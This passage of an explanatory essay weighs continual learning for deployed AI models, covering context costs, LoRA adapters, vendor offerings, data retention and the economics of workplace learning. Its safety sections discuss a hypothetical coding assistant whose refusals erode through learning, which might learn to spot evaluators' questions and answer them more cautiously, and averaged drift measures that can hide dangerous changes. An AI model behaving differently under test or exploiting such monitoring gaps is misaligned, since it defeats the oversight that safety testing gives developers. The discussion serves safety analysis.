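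### The cost and confusion of rereading

If the invoice agent carried 500,000 tokens of notes and handled each invoice in one call, it would reread 150 million tokens of notes a week to process 600,000 tokens of invoices. Caching makes this cheaper, but shortening the notes to 10,000 tokens helps more, because the agent would then reread only 3 million tokens a week. Private weights also have a recurring cost, since a firm would have to retrain them for each new model release.

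Long contexts can also make a model perform worse. Patel told Amodei that people notice models getting worse at considering everything in a very long context. Amodei replied that companies may train a model on short contexts and then sell it with long ones, in which case training on longer contexts should help. Even a short note can make answers worse if the model can't tell when it applies. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept using an irrelevant stored note in its answers, while Claude ignored it.

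A commenter on the essay suggested using recursive language models to keep most of the text out of the context. The text is stored in a programming environment, where the model searches it and calls itself on the relevant parts. The commenter said this greatly improved results on long texts and, with GPT-5, hardly changed the median cost, but each run took several times as long. That delay would be tolerable for processing invoices, but not for answering a customer on the phone.

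### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Some of what workers know leaves no record, such as what the clerk learned from a phone call to the steel supplier. An adapter can't learn from an unrecorded call either, so this isn't an argument for changing the weights. The firm has to record more, or let the agent ask questions, as Amodei imagined a model doing with Patel's staff. Other knowledge leaves plenty of records but is hard to put into words. The clerk's corrections show which mismatches she found suspicious, even if she can't explain why. A frozen model can learn from such examples by reading them, as Patel's writing assistant picked up his taste from paragraphs he had rewritten.

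Reading examples may not be enough to acquire a difficult skill. Another commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* argued that models can learn the rules of chess in context, but can't learn to play like the best humans that way and don't seem on track to. The author replied that Claude can already play a newly invented game to some extent after reading the rules and a few examples, and that a fresh copy would play better if it could read Claude's notes on its mistakes and the reasons for them. The author also suspected that people depend on long-term memory because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once, whereas a model can have a million tokens in context.

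Neither offered measurements, but the invented game seems closer to most office work than championship chess does. A model that already knows bookkeeping only has to learn how one firm does it. The objection is stronger for research, where a team develops new theory as it works and has to become fluent in it. A model that has to look up the theory every time may never know it well enough to extend it.

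## The case for keeping deployed models fixed

Some arguments for frozen models don't depend on how well a model can learn a job from notes. Even if changing the weights made a model better at processing invoices, the developer would be selling a model that nobody had tested in its current form. The oven maker might not be able to find out why an earlier version had approved a payment, and its suppliers' terms might end up in a model that its rivals use. People who raise these objections mostly accept that learning is useful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls the pressure toward continual learning "immense", but it also makes the best-known argument that such learning would undermine safety testing.

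### CodeBot six months after its safety test

CodeBot, the Initiative's hypothetical coding assistant, does well in tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security holes, and writes secure code by default. After release, it starts learning from its users.

Some of CodeBot's users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns from these discussions how to exploit the vulnerabilities, although nobody meant to teach it that, so the finding that it can give only limited help goes out of date.

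A model that learns from user satisfaction also refuses less and less over thousands of conversations, even if nobody sets out to attack it. Some users object to a refusal by saying that they are professionals testing a system's defences, and most are telling the truth. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 are honest. The model then gets 990 signals that it should have helped, and feedback from the ten liars doesn't correct it, because they are also pleased when it helps.

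A new round of tests would reveal both changes. The Initiative also suggests, more tentatively, that CodeBot could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions evaluators ask and answer them more cautiously, which the tests might not reveal.

The example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how fast a real product would drift. But its mechanism is plausible. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the same weights that hold its skills, and later learning can overwrite that training. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Stephanie Chan points out that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data has already weakened models' safety training.

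Fazl Barez, who wrote the CodeBot essay, is also one of the researchers behind a more formal version of the argument. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe an AI system's answer *y* to a question *x* as a draw from

$$p(y \mid z, x),$$

where *z* is the system's internal state, including its weights and any memories. Evaluators test the system in its starting state, *z*₀. A frozen system without memory always returns to *z*₀, so the results apply to every user until the next release. In a system that learns, *z* depends on what each copy has experienced. The same question can then get different answers in March and September, or from two customers' copies on the same day.

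Ideally, evaluators would retest a system after each change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when systems adapt often and separately for each user. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and giving each an hour-long test would mean running 30,000 tests at any one time. Chan also warns that models might adapt to tests they are given repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into their learning.

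Developers would lose other protections too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes safety work as having a "last-mover advantage" because no learning follows it. For instance, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a model that learns on the job may encounter it there. An attacker could also teach the model something harmful through a series of examples that each look harmless. This is harder to detect than a bad dataset sent to a fine-tuning service, which can scan the whole dataset before training starts.

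### Amodei on doing without continual learning

In February 2026, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Dario Amodei whether AI agents would keep their trained values once millions of them were interacting with one another. Amodei replied that today's agents have fixed weights. They meet a huge number of situations where something could go wrong, but "it's like it's the same person, so the alignment is a constant thing". He said fixed weights had made safety easier and continual learning would introduce new alignment problems.

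Amodei doubted that continual learning was needed, and suggested that doing without it might be one way to make AI systems safe. An international treaty could then rule out continual learning while allowing other kinds of AI development. He was still very sceptical about such treaties, but thought that this kind at least didn't seem "dead on arrival". He told Patel that same month that Anthropic was working on continual learning. This didn't contradict his suggestion, since a company can study a method without releasing it, but he was describing a possibility rather than a policy.

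A treaty of this kind would be hard to write. If it banned only changes to the weights during use, a company could retrain its model every hour and call each version a release, so the treaty would also have to require tests between versions. Downloadable models add to the difficulty, because anyone with the weights can keep training them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that there will be open-source agents with unrestricted updates once continual learning is widespread. If those agents were much more capable than restricted ones, commercial developers might feel obliged to allow unrestricted updates too.

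According to the same essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer such agents to the public, and might instead keep a learning agent for their own research and sell tested snapshots of it. Customers would then get fixed weights, but the company would still be using untested versions internally, where a failure could also do great harm.

Constant alignment is an advantage only if the alignment is good, since a frozen model keeps its faults until the next release. The essay points out that developers could quickly retrain a learning agent after it misbehaved in an unfamiliar situation, which might work better than the usual fix of adding a line to its instructions. However, a method that works well for teaching skills may not work as well for correcting values.

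### How notes change a tested system

Amodei's "same person" also behaves differently in different places because it reads different things there. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that long conversations can weaken a model's refusals and reduce its accuracy. This happens with the weights fixed, and they think similar failures are plausible in systems that keep files between sessions. The argument about testing therefore also applies to a frozen model with memory. Evaluators may have tested the invoice agent with an empty folder, but the oven maker uses it with six months of notes.

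Evaluators could fill the folder before testing, but it is hard to do this realistically. They can easily invent 200 supplier notes, but it is much harder to imitate how a clerk's correction in March led to a shortcut in April, which caused a mistake in May and then a new rule. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses doubt that anyone could reproduce months of such connected events before a release. It also expresses cautious optimism that today's audits will remain good enough for agents that learn in text and can't move too far from the tested model.

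The reason for this optimism is that people can inspect and undo what such an agent has learned. A filter can check the notes the agent kept, and anyone can delete a bad one. Emptying the folder restores the tested system, and nothing in the folder can overwrite the safety training in the weights, though a note may still lead the model to act against it. These advantages shrink as the folder grows. At 10,000 tokens a day, six months of notes comes to about 1.8 million tokens, which is more than anyone would read.

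Text is riskier in one respect because it is easy to copy. An agent whose experience is all in files could start another agent with the same files, without anyone having to steal the model's weights. Agents that share a memory could also pass bad ideas directly to one another.

### Safeguards for models that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several safeguards for models whose weights change in use, while conceding that none is fully developed. One is a limit on drift, with an automatic retest whenever a model moves too far from its tested state. The Initiative leaves open how to measure the distance. One option is to put *N* fixed questions to both versions and average the difference between their answers:

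$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_t(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

Here *p*₀ is the tested version and *p*ₜ is the current one. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical.

An average can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns biological weapons, and the model's answer to it shifts by 5 while the others stay the same, so *D* is 0.0005. A harmless change of style that shifted every answer by 0.01 would produce a *D* twenty times as high. Separate limits for dangerous subjects would help, but only with dangers someone had anticipated. Measuring how far the weights have moved would be no safer, since unlearning methods can suppress a model's knowledge with changes so small that rounding the weights erases them.

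Another proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the model and let the rest learn. Chan compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's web of beliefs, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge but seldom those at the centre. She asks whether existing methods to limit forgetting could protect such a core. Adding an adapter to a frozen model does not reliably protect safety behaviour, because the adapter affects the output of the whole system and can override a refusal without changing the weights underneath. However, detaching the adapter is a simple way to restore the tested model.

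The Initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to check a model's internal mechanisms directly. If they had found, say, the 50 features responsible for refusals, they could inspect those features after every batch of updates and perhaps notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and tracking mechanisms as a model learns is an open research problem.

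With continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model for as long as it was in use instead of approving it once. Pacchiardi and colleagues outline how evaluators might do something similar. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated careers, pausing its learning at intervals to test it. They would use the records to train a second system to forecast how a deployed copy would change. A "circuit-breaker" would stop or reverse the deployed copy's learning if the forecasts became unreliable.

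These forecasts may fail for the same reason that long-range weather forecasts do. Suppose two copies differ by a tiny amount ε, and each update multiplies the difference by λ. After *n* updates the difference is

$$\varepsilon\lambda^n.$$

If each update multiplies the difference between two copies by 1.01, a thousand updates make it about 21,000 times as large, while a factor of 0.99 shrinks it to about 1/23,000 of its original size. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend learning rules that make copies converge. They don't know how unstable real systems are, and suggest measuring this in today's note-keeping agents. Evaluators can prove that a system is unstable by finding one pair of copies that diverge, but they can't prove that it is stable by running any number of simulations in which copies don't diverge.

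Chan suggests an easier check, which is to test whether a model behaves consistently when irrelevant details change. This works even when the right answer changes over time. Traffic laws may change, but a self-driving car should obey them the same way by day and by night. The invoice agent should make the same decision about an invoice whether it arrives as a scan or a PDF. An agent that was consistently wrong would pass, and Chan doesn't expect such checks to be enough on their own. Until better methods exist, the surest way to know what a changed model will do is to freeze it and test it, as developers do now.

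### A disputed payment

Suppose the oven maker's steel supplier starts listing freight separately in August but forgets to take it out of the unit prices. On 14 September, the invoice agent approves an invoice that charges £3,200 of freight twice. The firm notices in December and needs to know why the agent approved the payment and whether it made the same mistake elsewhere.

If an agent wrongly approved a steel invoice, an engineer can look for the cause by experiment, provided the model is frozen and the firm kept good records. Suppose the firm's software saved the invoice, the instructions, the agent's notes and the name of the dated model version. The engineer runs the same request 100 times, because the model chooses its words partly at random, and the agent approves the invoice 96 times. The engineer then removes an old note about freight and repeats the test, and the agent approves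 the invoice only five times. The note was the main cause, so the engineer corrects it and reruns the agent on every steel invoice since August.

If the weights had been changing during use, the September model might no longer exist. The Initiative points out that a harmful decision could then result from the original training, later learning or both, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible. Going back to the August version would remove the bad habit, but also everything else the model had learned since. If the model were shared, every other customer would lose those months of learning too.

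However, an audit requires only a saved copy of the version that made the decision, so the model can keep changing. A model the size of Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so hourly copies would fill about 1.2 petabytes in a year, which a large developer could store. If the model changed after every conversation, the developer could save occasional copies and log the updates in between.

The Initiative wants such logs to be compulsory. A log would show which invoices the model learned from before it made the mistake, but not which of them caused it. To find out, the developer might have to retrain the model without the suspect invoices, which is much more work than deleting a note and running the request again.

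A frozen model also doesn't guarantee that an audit is possible. OpenAI is about to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07, so a customer who in January disputes a decision the model made in November won't be able to repeat it. Some of the newer models in OpenAI's documentation, such as gpt-6-astra, have no date in their names, and the Initiative complains that outsiders know little about how often developers update their models. Auditors also need saved versions of the agent's notes, because if the agent overwrites its folder every day, they can't explain the September payment from the September weights alone.

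### What providers promise about customers' data

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees. Anthropic promises never to change this in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, but approved customers can have their content excluded. It also promises businesses that nobody else will use their custom models. Consumers have weaker protection. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic train on feedback and on chats flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out.

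While these promises hold, a shared model can't learn from most business use. Customers could give permission, perhaps in return for the discounts Patel expects, but they would find it hard to withdraw later. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, required each side to destroy the other's confidential information on request, apart from automatic backups. A developer can delete logs, but if a shared model had learned from the information, the developer might have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and retrain on everyone else's data. Until then, the model might reveal the oven maker's freight terms in answer to a rival's question. Notes shared between customers could leak in the same way, but notes in the firm's own storage would not reach other customers.

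Privacy and safety can favour different designs. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' prompts and the model's replies for 30 days, because some misuse can be seen only across many sessions or accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found this difficult to accept. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged the same safety problem and previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this system with Anthropic's policy.

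In September Anthropic announced its own alternative, designed with more than 100 customers. Automated monitoring would continue, but customers could keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review any warnings. In November Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for the Fable and Mythos models, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers.

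Businesses that objected to having logs kept for 30 days are unlikely to let a shared model learn permanently from the same data. They would have less reason to refuse an adapter that learned only from their own data, was used by nobody else and could be deleted completely.

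## The case for a separate learner for each customer

Some companies expect that demand for AI that learns on the job will lead to many small learners, each confined to one customer, rather than a single model that learns from everyone. Jessy Lin, a co-founder of Engram, gave two reasons in her interview with Sequoia Capital. Much of what people want a model to learn is private and will never reach a developer's training data. Some of it also conflicts, because different companies want the same task done differently.

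### How an adapter works

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Take a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which contains 16.8 million weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. For an input *x*, the adapted model computes

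$$(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).$$

*A* reduces the 4,096 numbers of the input to 16, and *B* turns those 16 into a correction of 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the usual output of *W*. The number 16 is called the adapter's rank. Together *A* and *B* have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, 1/128 as many as *W*. Training usually starts with *B* set to zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

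The low rank limits what an adapter can learn, since every correction to *W* has to pass through those 16 numbers. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes with your own changes in a cookbook, and points out that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them. The invoice agent can already do bookkeeping, so a low-rank adapter may be enough for the changes it needs.

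Serving small adapters also takes little memory. Suppose a model of 7 billion weights has 32 layers, and a customer's adapter corrects four matrices of this size in each layer. The adapter has 16.8 million weights, as many as one of the matrices it corrects, and takes up 34 megabytes. A thousand customers' adapters take up 34 gigabytes, while a thousand copies of the whole model would take up 14 terabytes.

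When requests from many customers arrive together, the server multiplies all of them by the shared *W* in one batch. It then looks up each customer's *A* and *B* and adds that customer's correction, which takes less than 1% more arithmetic for each matrix. This keeps most of the efficiency of large batches, so the oven maker doesn't need thousands of simultaneous requests of its own.

*WASP* (2026), a method for personalising a language model, gives each user a LoRA adapter on a shared frozen model and keeps updating that adapter as the user asks questions. The method is meant to make the computation needed for each update depend on the amount of new data, regardless of the length of the user's history.

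### Engram's models for teams

Engram launched publicly in June 2026 with $98 million from investors including Sequoia, whose partners conducted the interview. Venture Capital Access Online's *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026), which reprints the company's press release, names three early partners: Microsoft, the workspace company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. The work with Microsoft is still a pilot, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Engram trains a model for each team on its documents and its conversations with agents, mostly using adapters. It began with teams because they keep more records than individuals do and organise them better.

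The founders want to keep using notes. Dan Biderman, the chief executive, calls them very valuable, but says that people also come back to work the next day with some new intuition about where to look. He thinks retrieval's main weakness is that a model has to know what to search for. The invoice agent can easily find every invoice from the steel supplier, but it is less likely to find a fraud from two years ago that involved a different supplier, unless something about today's invoice suggests the search. Lin thinks a model can make such associations only in its weights. Neither founder offered a measurement, and a frozen model also makes associations among things in its context.

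Biderman said that a model trained on a company's data can answer some questions within 100 tokens, where the best frontier models would use 100,000. That is a thousandfold reduction, but a moment earlier he had spoken of a hundredfold one. Engram's press release claims "up to 100x", and in it Notion's co-founder Simon Last reports "an order of magnitude". These figures could all be true of different questions. Last's is the most useful because he is testing the product, although he is a partner and was speaking in Engram's own announcement. He also says only that the models approach frontier quality, whereas the release says they match or beat it.

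Like Patel, Engram's founders object to how much working data a model keeps for text in its context. Sabri Eyuboglu, the chief technology officer, says that the data for a 70,000-word contract can exceed 100 gigabytes, though at the rate for Llama 3 70B it would be closer to 30. Cartridges, a method that Eyuboglu developed with others before Engram existed, replaces this data with a much smaller substitute. Software generates practice conversations about the documents and uses them to train the substitute, which the model can reuse for every later query. A cartridge takes the place of text in the context, but people can't read it, just as they can't read an adapter.

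Biderman concedes that facts that change constantly are hard to put into weights, and that nobody has worked out which knowledge should go there and which should stay in files. The oven maker should clearly keep its suppliers' bank details in a file.

### Continual learning as a service

A customer could also buy learning as a service. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an adapter while the customer's agent is working. The customer changes one line of code to send the agent's requests to the CLaaS server. The server answers using a frozen model and an adapter, and stores each attempt at a task with its score. Once it has stored enough attempts, a second processor trains the adapter on random batches of them while the first keeps answering requests. The server then loads the updated adapter without stopping.

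Real work can't be repeated at will, so CLaaS reuses each attempt in several updates. This helped up to a point, but attempts kept too long made training unstable because the model had changed since producing them.

Fallah and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had to obey complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved. Qwen obeyed the rules 27.2% of the time without any learning, 24.1% with earlier examples in its context, and 75.2% with the best of three training methods, after only 100 scenarios. That is a large gain from little data, but the test covered one adapter on one task, and a collection of examples is a weaker baseline than well-kept notes.

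The test also had an automatic checker to score every attempt, whereas the oven maker has a clerk who corrects some of the agent's mistakes, usually in words. The best training method can use feedback in words, and Fallah and colleagues hope to do without scores. But the system they describe doesn't test an updated adapter before putting it into use, so each customer could end up with its own CodeBot.

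### What the large companies sell

Large AI companies have mostly sold customisation as a project. The customer supplies data, gets a changed model and perhaps repeats the process later. OpenAI tried this on the largest scale. It opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option" in 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose it in January.

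According to Tessl, this happened because better general models have reduced the need. If so, it is real evidence against separate learners, because OpenAI was well placed to make money from them. It is weaker evidence against adapters that keep learning, because OpenAI's customers trained on a fixed set of examples.

By contrast, Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a private preview in June, in which models practise a customer's own workflows by reinforcement learning, without the data leaving the customer's control. Microsoft reports that its human resources department raised successful task completion from 13% to 87%. But the product also changes the skills and software around the model, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the new weights.

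In November Microsoft went further and offered to license the weights of its MAI models so that companies could adapt them. Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* quotes AT&T as saying that its tuned version analyses 5G networks better than GPT-6.1 Sol and 50 times more cheaply. Companies select the successes on their sales pages, and some of that saving may come simply from using a smaller model. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* promises that a customer's institutional knowledge "stays yours". However, customers are allowed to run the licensed weights only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as Dobler (2026) points out in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*.

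The French developer Mistral AI makes freedom from any one cloud a selling point. In March 2026 it launched Forge, which VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes as a platform covering everything from pre-training on internal documents to reinforcement learning. Mistral AI's *Build AI models that know your enterprise* displays the logos of ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency. Two days after the launch, Gartner warned in *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026) that companies would need staff for the extra work of maintaining and governing their own model.

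Transformer reported early in 2026 that Google's Vertex AI lets customers use LoRA on Gemini. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) includes an open-weight model among the main launches at Amazon's December conference. Anyone with suitable hardware can train an adapter for an open-weight model, and no supplier can later withdraw the service.

These offers leave a firm like the oven maker with few choices. Microsoft's Frontier Tuning preview comes with Microsoft engineers, and its licensed weights are at first available only through similar engagements. An easier product, Copilot Tuning, was open only to organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences, according to itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning*. Microsoft then planned to pause Copilot Tuning from August, start a new preview in September and release it fully in December, as itelio's *Updates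 to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio* reports.

Start-ups need access to a model's weights to add an adapter for each customer, so they can't use whichever model they like. Biderman says Engram could work with the owner of a closed model, but that open models are easiest. A small firm may therefore have to choose between an open model trained on its business and a stronger closed model that is given notes about it.

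### When an adapter pays for itself

Engram's customers hope to save money by putting less text into each prompt. If it costs *C* to train and test an adapter, and the adapter lets each query leave out *T* tokens at a price of *p* per token, it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{Tp}$$

queries. Suppose the invoice agent reads 25,000 tokens of notes and past cases with each invoice, at an assumed price of £2 per million tokens. OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed cut its prompts by 80% when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same cut here would remove 20,000 tokens and save 4p an invoice. If the adapter cost £1,000, it would pay for itself after 25,000 invoices, or 83 weeks of the oven maker's work.

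Prompt caching greatly reduces the adapter's savings. The company that hosts the model keeps the working data for text it has recently read, and charges less when the same text comes again. If it charged a tenth of the normal price for that text, the adapter would save only 0.4p an invoice and would take 250,000 invoices, or 16 years, to recover the £1,000.

No adapter will last that long, since OpenAI is retiring GPT-5 after about 70 weeks. In that time, the adapter would pay for itself only at a firm with at least 360 invoices a week, or 3,600 with caching. An adapter that kept learning would cost more to train. In practice the saving would fall somewhere between the estimates with and without caching, because caching works only on text that repeats exactly and the agent would look up different past cases for different invoices. When Sequoia's Sonya Huang asked whether caching solved the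 problem, Lin answered "to some extent" and returned to her argument about associations.

The adapter could be worth more for improving the work than for shortening prompts. If it saved a clerk five minutes on one invoice in 20, at £20 an hour, it would save about 8p an invoice and pay for itself in 38 weeks, even with caching. But it would have to save that time over an agent with good notes, and only an experiment can show whether it would.

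### Rebuilding, testing and scarce data

An adapter is a correction to one model. The next model's matrices may have different dimensions, and even if they don't, the correction will have a different effect on the new weights. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private version of someone else's program, which is easy to create but hard to maintain. Customers can sometimes keep using a fine-tuned model for longer by changing hosts. OpenAI retires GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions in January 2027, while Microsoft scheduled deployments of fine-tuned GPT-4o to run until the end of March.

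A firm that has kept its clerks' corrections can train a new adapter on them, so the corrections are a more durable asset than the adapter. Keeping them doesn't commit the firm to using adapters.

Every new adapter also needs its own safety test. With thousands of customers, specialists could examine only a small sample, and automatic tests would have to cover the rest. But a bad adapter harms only one customer, and the host can restore the previous one without affecting anyone else.

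Privacy inside a firm can require more than one adapter. Microsoft says only people with access to the underlying data can use a model tuned on it. If the oven maker trained one adapter on all its files, including payroll, hardly any of its staff could use it. Separate adapters for purchasing and payroll would solve this, but each would have less data to learn from.

Small firms have little data, but *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) offers encouraging evidence in addition to the CLaaS result. Qwen3-8B learned three preferences one after another, in 500 interactions each, only from a user's responses to its answers, and it didn't lose the earlier ones. The invoice agent handles 1,500 invoices, the same total, in five weeks. If the clerks react to only one in ten, though, collecting 1,500 reactions takes almost a year. A preference for concise answers can also show in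 almost every reply, whereas the cleaning contractor restarts its invoice numbers only once a year, so the agent has far fewer chances to learn about the restart.

### How many learners there would be

Confining each adapter to one customer means giving up most of the pooled learning that Patel finds promising. Suppose a fraudster invents a new kind of false invoice and tries it on 10,000 firms. The first firm to catch it can train only its own adapter, so the other 9,999 firms remain exposed until somebody publishes a warning or the developer trains the next base model to recognise the trick.

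Biderman imagines hundreds of millions of personalised models. In the example of the 7-billion-weight model, a customer's adapter adds only 0.24% to the weights, so the customers' models would share most of their abilities and faults. But each would learn separately after release. A firm could run a hundred copies of its adapter at once and still have a single learner, as long as the copies received the same updates.

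It is less clear how long such a learner lasts. When the base model is retired, the adapter can no longer be used, and a new one trained on the same archive may behave somewhat differently. Each customer therefore has a series of adapters over time, trained on a growing archive. Learners also needn't match people or firms one to one. Lin doesn't want her tools to remember her working life in her private one, so she would have at least two learners. Biderman would like people to take some of what a model has learned to their next job, without their old employer's secrets, so one learner might serve several employers in turn.

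## How much human workers learn on the job

How useful a learner trained at one employer would be to the next depends on how much of what it learned applies there. Labour economists have studied the same question in human workers since the 1960s. Their work also bears on Patel's premise that workers owe much of their value to experience. People learn a great deal at work, but most of it seems to concern their occupation rather than their employer. A developer could in principle teach a model this occupational knowledge before selling it.

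### Who pays for training

Gary Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general training from specific training. General training is useful at many firms. A machinist who trained in the army, for example, can use the skill in a steel or aircraft plant. Specific training raises a worker's output more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere, as when a clerk gets to know how the oven maker's suppliers write their invoices. Becker's condition for a firm in a competitive market is

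$$MP'_0 + G = W_0 + C.$$

*MP*′₀ is what the trainee could produce in the first period if she spent no time on training, and *W*₀ is her wage in that period. *C* is the cost of training, including lost output. *G* is the present value of what the firm gains later by paying her less than she produces. In equilibrium, the later gains to the firm and the worker add up to *C*.

Suppose a new clerk could produce £30,000 of work in her first year without training. Training her costs £4,000 and raises her second-year output by £4,200. At 5% interest, that gain is worth £4,000 in the first year, the same as the cost of the training.

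| What the clerk learns | First-year wage | Second-year wage | Who pays for the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General bookkeeping | £26,000 | £34,200 | The clerk |
| The suppliers' habits, at the firm's expense | £30,000 | £30,000 | The firm |
| The suppliers' habits, at shared expense | £28,000 | £32,100 | Half each |

If she learns bookkeeping, other firms will offer her £34,200 in the second year. The oven maker has to match that offer, so it gains nothing from the training and won't pay for it. She pays instead, by accepting a lower wage at first. If she learns the suppliers' habits, other firms will still offer only £30,000. The oven maker could pay for all of that training and keep the whole gain, but it would lose the £4,000 it spent if she left after a year. If they share the cost and the gain, she has a reason to stay and the firm has a reason to keep her. Becker quotes Alfred Marshall's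 example of a head clerk whose departure might cost the business several times his salary, even though he couldn't earn half that salary elsewhere.

Kenneth Arrow, also writing in 1962, treated learning as a by-product of production and called this learning by doing. He cited aircraft factories, where the labour needed to build the *N*th airframe of a given type was proportional to *N*<sup>−1/3</sup>. Each doubling of the number built cut the labour per airframe by about 21%. A factory that had built 1,000 airframes had to build another 1,000 to get the same percentage saving it got from building its second. Patel expects similar diminishing returns from his million AI consultants.

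Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, doubted that purely local knowledge could be worth very much. The usual examples, such as knowing where the toilets are or whom to ask for help, seemed minor beside the general skills people learn at work. He proposed that all skills are general but that firms combine them in different proportions. He knew of a start-up whose managers needed tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms use each of these, but hardly any other firm needs all three in the same mix. With two skills, *A* and *B*, a worker's potential earnings at firm *i* are

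$$y_i = \lambda_i A + (1-\lambda_i)B,$$

where λ is the weight the firm puts on skill *A*. Someone with 80 units of tax knowledge and 20 of programming earns 68 at a firm where λ is 0.8, but only 50 at a firm where λ is 0.5. She loses 18 by moving, although both firms use both skills.

People specialise because learning takes time. A model with 80 units of each skill would be worth 80 at either firm, so it would lose nothing by moving. If Lazear is right, some of what looks like firm-specific learning in people is an uneven mix of general skills, which a broadly trained model wouldn't have to learn on the job.

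### How pay rises with time at one employer

Economists usually estimate firm-specific learning by measuring how much wages rise with tenure, the time a worker has spent with one employer. Simple comparisons exaggerate the effect because workers who suit their jobs tend both to earn more and to stay longer. To avoid this, Altonji and Shakotko (1985), in *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, used changes in tenure within each job instead of differences between workers. They found that tenure had little effect and that general experience and moving to better jobs explained most wage growth. In the version published in 1987, their preferred estimate was that ten years of tenure raised wages by about 7%.

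In 1991 Robert Topel estimated that ten years with an employer raised the typical American man's wage by more than 25%. His method subtracts the value of general experience from the growth of pay within a job. If pay rises by 5% a year within jobs, and each extra year of earlier experience raises starting pay by 3%, the remaining 2% a year is attributed to tenure. Experienced workers have had longer to find a job that suits them, so part of the 3% may reflect better matches rather than experience. Topel therefore regarded his estimate as a lower bound.

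In *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, Altonji and Williams (2005) reexamined the data to find out why Topel's estimate differed so much from Altonji and Shakotko's. Topel had paired wages with tenure from a different year, used a separate survey to remove the general trend in wages, and used a different estimator. Altonji and Williams estimated that ten years of tenure raises wages by about 12%, and thought even this was probably too high because of how all three studies measured wages.

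Estimates still differ. Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, reviewed 47 studies and found estimates of the wage rise from ten years with one employer ranging from about zero to almost 30%, many between 0 and 5%. They then applied several methods to the same British payroll records, with 671,087 yearly observations. A version of Altonji and Shakotko's method gave a rise of almost 7% after ten years. Methods that controlled for all fixed characteristics of each worker-employer pairing gave no statistically significant rise.

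Much of the apparent wage gain from staying with one employer comes from experience in an industry or occupation. *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* reports that the return to seniority almost vanishes after accounting for total experience in the industry. Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii estimated in 2009 that five years in an occupation raised wages by 12 to 20%, and that time with an employer or in an industry added relatively little once occupational experience was accounted for. *How general is human capital?* attributes up to 52% of wage growth to skill at particular tasks, which people can take to other occupations that involve similar tasks.

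These results favour a shared model or frequent new releases over a separate learner for each customer, because a developer can teach occupational skills once and sell them to everyone. But pay is a poor measure of what people learn. In the second row of the table, the clerk's output rises by 14% but her wage doesn't change. Theodoropoulos and Singleton warn that low returns to tenure may only mean that employers keep most of the benefit of what workers learn.

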